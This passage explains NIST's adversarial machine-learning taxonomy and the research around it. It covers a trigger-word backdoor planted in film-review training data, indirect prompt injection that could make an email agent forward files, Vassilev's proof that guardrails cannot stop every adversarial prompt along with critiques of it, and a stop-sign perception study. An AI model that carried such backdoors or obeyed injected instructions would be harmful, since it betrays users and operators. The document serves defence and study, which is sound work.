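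The developer could look for strange words that occur under only one label, but a careful attacker would use an ordinary phrase. The developer could also check all 25,000 reviews by hand, but not the billions of web pages used to train a large language model.

### The taxonomy

The zorvex attack has little in common with a doctored road sign that confuses a car, or with a prompt that gets a chatbot to reveal private data. Researchers had also given similar attacks different names. NIST first tried to organize the field in October 2019, with a draft taxonomy that Elham Tabassi, who had helped fund BowTie, wrote with four co-authors, who did not include Vassilev.

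His involvement began with a new draft in March 2023, written with Oprea as first author. Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, both from the AI security company Robust Intelligence, joined for the finished edition of January 2024, and Vassilev became first author. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute joined for the March 2025 edition, which was still current in December 2026.

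The taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, as NIST (2025) sets out. The zorvex attack would come out like this:

- Type of system: predictive AI, which sorts or forecasts, as opposed to generative AI, which produces text or images.
- Stage: training. The studio plants the backdoor then, although it uses it only after the classifier is in service.
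- Goal: a violation of integrity, meaning that the system gives the wrong answers the attacker wants. If the studio had scrambled thousands of labels to make the classifier useless for everyone, the goal would have been to break its availability. Stealing private information from a model is a breach of privacy.
- Capabilities: control over a small part of the training data, including the labels, and over the text of the reviews it later wants to promote.
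- Knowledge: almost none. The studio needs to know where the training reviews come from, but not how the network works or what its weights are. The usual term is a black-box attack.

Sorting attacks this way helps a defender see where to intervene. A filter on incoming reviews could stop this attack only if the defender knew the secret word, while better control over who supplies the training data could prevent it altogether. Clean training data would not protect against evasion, in which the studio rewords one bad review until the classifier accepts it, but a filter might.

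The 2024 edition divided attacks into evasion, poisoning, privacy and "abuse" attacks. *NIST Releases Guidance on AI Cyberattacks* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, gives a doctored visual cue for a self-driving car as an example of evasion, and many copies of the same false information as an example of poisoning. In an abuse attack, the attacker plants material in a source such as a web page to repurpose a generative system.

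In 2025 the authors revised the part on generative AI. They dropped "abuse" as an attacker's goal and introduced "misuse enablement", which means getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its output. They kept the attacker's goal separate from the route the attacker takes. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user and types the hostile prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the system will read while working for someone else. The same page could also be a poisoning attack if a developer collects it as training data.

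The 2025 edition also discusses AI agents, systems that use software tools and act on their own. A hidden instruction may make a chatbot give a bad answer, but it could make an agent with access to someone's email forward their files. The edition gives the attacks identifying codes so that two security teams can be sure they mean the same one.

Both editions cover defences as well as attacks. When NIST released the 2024 edition, it announced that no foolproof method yet existed for protecting AI from misdirection. Vassilev said in the announcement that the available defences "lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks", and asked other researchers to develop better ones. He added that some theoretical problems in securing AI were still unsolved, and said anyone who claimed otherwise was selling snake oil. His 2026 proof about guardrails addresses one of those problems.

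The taxonomy's main weakness is that it is based on a survey of the research literature, and the attacks researchers publish are not necessarily the ones criminals use. Before Anderson joined the project, he, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that academics concentrate on mathematically sophisticated attacks, while real attackers usually get by with simple methods. A company can use the taxonomy to find out which attacks are possible, but not which are likely or how much damage each would do.

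In the 2024 release, Oprea said that most of the attacks were fairly easy to mount and required little knowledge of the system. For poisoning attacks, she said, a few dozen poisoned samples could be enough to mount one. That is a good reason to take the attacks seriously before they become common, but it doesn't help a company with a limited budget decide what to fix first. The severity scores that Vassilev is helping to develop at OWASP are closer to what such a company needs.

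Vassilev co-wrote NIST's Special Publication 800-218A (2024), which extends the agency's advice on secure software development to generative AI. Among other things, it recommends that developers check the integrity of training data before using it.

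## The limits of guardrails and the testing of self-driving perception

Vassilev (2026) concluded in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no developer can write a set of guardrails that stops every adversarial prompt, an input written to make an AI system do what its operator's policy forbids. Whether such a set was possible was one of the theoretical problems he had called unsolved in 2024. The article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

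Vassilev defines "aligned" and "secure" narrowly. He calls an AI system aligned if it processes the prompts its policy accepts and blocks all the others, and secure if it keeps doing so when someone tries to make it fail. His definition of alignment leaves out cases such as an agent deleting files that nobody asked it to delete, which researchers usually also count as alignment failures.

### The proof

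Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev relies on a version that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the complexity of strings of symbols.

The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Chaitin showed that every fixed set of axioms has a complexity limit that nobody can use the axioms to prove any particular string exceeds, even though nearly all long strings do.

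Vassilev applies this to prompts:

1. Take a checker, a program that reads a statement and a proposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. Assume that it never accepts a proof of something false.
2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a prompt.
3. Write a search program that tries every prompt and every proof up to length 1, then up to length 2, and so on. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the program outputs that x and stops.
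4. Work out how long the search program is. It contains the checker, a few loops and the number n, which takes up very little space. If everything else takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, writing n adds 20 bits, for a total of 10,020.
5. Suppose the search succeeds. Then a program of 10,020 bits has output x, although the checker has just accepted a proof that every program that outputs x is longer than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and the checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any prompt.

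Yet the statement is true of most long prompts, because there are far fewer short programs than long prompts. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs have at most n bits, so they can output fewer than one in a thousand of the strings that are n + 11 bits long.

Adding a rule doesn't remove the limit. It makes the checker longer, which makes the search program containing it longer, and the same contradiction appears at a somewhat larger n. In NIST's 9 June 2026 announcement of the article, Vassilev said of Gödel's theorem that you can add statements to deal with each problem, "but you're back to where you started."

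Real AI systems have a context window, a maximum amount of text they can take in at once, so Vassilev also proves a version for a finite set of prompts. Two further theorems extend the argument from guardrails to limits on what an AI system can prove. The unprovable statements are of a special kind, about the complexity of particular strings, and human mathematicians who work from fixed axioms face the same limit.

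### From complex prompts to forbidden ones

The proof shows that a checker cannot certify some prompts as complex. A guardrail has a different task, recognising forbidden prompts, and it is not clear that failure at one implies failure at the other.

Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains "zorvex", the word from the poisoned film reviews. A filter that looks for the word will catch all of them, including prompts millions of characters long whose complexity nobody could prove. But a hostile prompt of two plain sentences, with a complexity far below Chaitin's limit, can get past a real guardrail.

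A filter that refuses everything is an even simpler counterexample. It is finite and can't certify complexity either, but no adversarial prompt gets past it. Vassilev could reply that this filter isn't aligned in his sense, because it also blocks acceptable prompts. A proof would then have to use the requirement that acceptable prompts get through, which the contradiction above doesn't do.

The finite version has further problems. With finitely many prompts, a table could in principle list each one as allowed or forbidden, and a system that looked prompts up in it would never make a mistake. The argument also depends on the size of the checker. A window of a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) holds roughly 17 million bits, and no prompt in it can be much more complex than that, since a program can contain the prompt and print it. If the checker is a neural network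 with a billion 8-bit parameters, the search program containing it is about 8 billion bits long. The contradiction then arises only when n is above 8 billion, but no prompt in the window is that complex, so the statement is false for all of them and the checker has missed nothing. The argument does work for a small formal proof checker, but the filters and classifiers that companies use as guardrails don't check proofs.

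The best defence of Vassilev's conclusion relies on practical limits. A useful filter has to let legitimate prompts through, and the policies that matter forbid intentions rather than particular words. People can express those intentions in endless ways. Nobody could write the table listing every prompt either, because a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens allows around 10⁵¹² prompts of just 100 tokens. It's therefore very plausible that every useful guardrail has gaps. But this argument depends on the ambiguity of language and the number of possible prompts, and it would be just as strong without Gödel or Chaitin.

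No scholar seems to have published a reply to the proof by early December 2026, so these objections rest on the argument itself. The trade press mostly accepted the conclusion without question. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeated it the day after NIST's announcement.

### Related impossibility results

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved limits that bear more directly on filtering. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* shows that, for some language models, an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell apart from harmless ones. This result addresses the step missing from Vassilev's argument, the recognition of forbidden prompts. It is narrower than his claim because it covers only some models, and only filters with limited computing time. Ball and colleagues also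 found a setting in which filtering a model's output is intractable, and they argue that a safe system needs judgment inside the model as well as filters around it.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every possible AI system, whether its outputs will always be acceptable. But they also describe a system whose outputs always are, and which is more useful than a filter that refuses everything. A judge program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless stock answer. The guarantee holds as long as the model always finishes its computation, though the system loses some usefulness. The judge is hard to write because it has to capture what people want. Melo and colleagues note that a network whose input is always L bits long could be tested on all 2ᴸ inputs, but not in any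 practical amount of time.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that checking one finite system gives no guarantee about the next. If an AI can modify itself, a safety certificate covers only the version that was checked, and no algorithm can decide in general whether the modified version will still be safe.

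How a gatekeeper handles undecided cases also matters. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. A gatekeeper who watches the program run would catch a violation, but watching it run without one, for however long, would not prove that the program is safe.

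Pérez-Acle proves that if an n-bit rulebook never approves an unsafe program, it must fail to approve some safe program of about n bits. A system that rejects every program its rulebook cannot decide therefore loses some useful programs but admits no unsafe ones. A security hole appears only if the system admits undecided cases, as a chatbot does when it answers any prompt that its filters have not flagged. On this reading, incompleteness forces a choice between usefulness and security, which is weaker than the claim that an attacker can always get through.

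A time limit on the programs makes every case decidable, but a checker that is always right must run for almost the whole limit on some programs. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases are deliberately constructed and not typical. He adds that worst-case theorems like his don't show that deployed agents fail.

### Advice to defenders

According to NIST, Vassilev advises companies to have red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, search constantly for new adversarial prompts. Companies should keep updating their guardrails against what the teams find. They should also prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly, because some attack will eventually succeed.

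The aim is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Suppose a successful attack is worth $50,000 to a criminal. If a working prompt costs $1,000 to find, the attack is profitable. If regular updates raise that cost to $100,000, attacking a single company loses money. But Vassilev also warned that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system soon use it against others that share it. Against ten such companies, the same prompt would bring in $500,000 and be profitable again. A company that updates diligently may therefore still be exposed to a prompt that someone developed to attack its competitors.

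Encryption already relies on attacks being impractical. Trying all 2¹²⁸ possibilities would reveal a 128-bit key, but nobody has enough computing power to do it. Cryptographers can calculate how much computation that search would take. Nobody knows how many working prompts remain after an update, or how much effort it will take to find the next one, and the theorem provides no way to estimate either. It also doesn't show how to find such prompts, so publishing it gave attackers little help.

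None of this advice depends on the theorem. Software companies continuously test and patch their products without proof that another bug must exist, and Vassilev's taxonomy had covered the weaknesses of existing defences before he wrote the article. People already get past guardrails, which is reason enough to keep looking for gaps. If valid, the theorem would also show that no future set of rules could make this work unnecessary. That might matter to a manager who hopes to pay for security once, and NIST presented the proof as an argument against this "one and done" approach.

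### Recognising a stop sign

Fog or a badly parked van can make a vision system fail without any attacker. Vassilev co-wrote a report on a September 2023 workshop about standards for automated vehicles, according to NIST's list of his publications. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues later measured how bad conditions affect a car's ability to recognise a stop sign (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026).

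The team used five object-detection models: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. In his earlier work on film reviews and abusive posts, Vassilev had combined models to get more accurate answers. Here the team also measured how much the models' results differed. In most of the tests, a car in the driving simulator CARLA approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. At each distance, every model gave a probability that the sign was there. The team counted any probability below 0.20 as zero, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the five numbers.

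To pass, the mean had to reach 0.75 while the car still had room to stop, and then stay there. The stopping distance in metres is

sr/3.6 + s²/(250f)

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 30 miles per hour (48.29 km/h), with a one-second reaction and f = 0.75 for dry asphalt, the car travels 13.4 metres before it starts to brake and 12.4 metres while braking, about 26 metres in all. The test is fairly strict, because if one model misses the sign completely, the other four must average almost 0.94 to bring the mean up to 0.75.

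The first set of tests had 972 scenarios. It combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, from none to severe. Another 1,056 scenarios had harsher weather and more obstacles, including trees, graffiti and patterns that other researchers had designed to confuse vision models. Fog and a low sun did the most damage. Many scenarios went well, but Vassilev and colleagues describe several that did not:

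| Conditions | Mean at the stopping distance | Distance at which the mean reached 0.75 and stayed there |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | about 0 | under 13.6 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | about 0 | about 12.6 m |
| Heavy rain, fog and a low sun, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Clear day, sign with altered colour, contrast and texture | 0.40 | about 8 m |
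| Fog and a low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The ambulance on a clear day is perhaps the most worrying case because it is so ordinary. A car that recognises the sign at 13.6 metres and takes a second to react will start braking just as it reaches the sign.

Confidence could also fall as the car got closer. With the altered sign, mean confidence dropped from about 0.65 at 35 metres to 0.15 at 32 metres. A car that had begun to brake might then have stopped braking. The models' outputs also differed less during this drop, because they now gave a low probability that a sign was there.

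This exposes a weakness in using disagreement as a warning. Vassilev and colleagues treat a low mean with little disagreement as evidence that the whole system has failed. That makes sense in an experiment, where the researchers know where the sign is. On the road, there is no such reference, and five models that all miss a sign give the same result as they would if there were no sign.

The same thing happened when a person drove a real car towards a stop sign at 25 miles per hour while someone stood partly in front of the sign. None of the five models recognised the sign until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 metres, and the mean reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres. In a run at 10 miles per hour, the models recognised the sign at 28 metres, stopped recognising it at about 10 metres and recognised it again at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres.

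The team reported only these two real-world runs, which show that the simulated failures can happen on a road but not how often. The simulator's pictures are not photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its cameras don't blur at speed. The models were trained on a general collection of photographs rather than driving footage, and the team used only the camera, although the test car also had radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A commercial self-driving system might therefore do better.

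The test was too lenient for wet roads because the team used the dry-road stopping distance in every simulated scenario, even those with heavy rain. By their own formula, a car on wet asphalt with f = 0.25 needs about 51 metres to stop, twice the dry-road distance, so a scenario could pass the test even though a real car would have slid past the sign. They also give no overall failure rate for the roughly 2,000 scenarios. Even with one, a regulator would need to know how often each combination of weather and obstruction occurs on real roads to estimate the danger to drivers.
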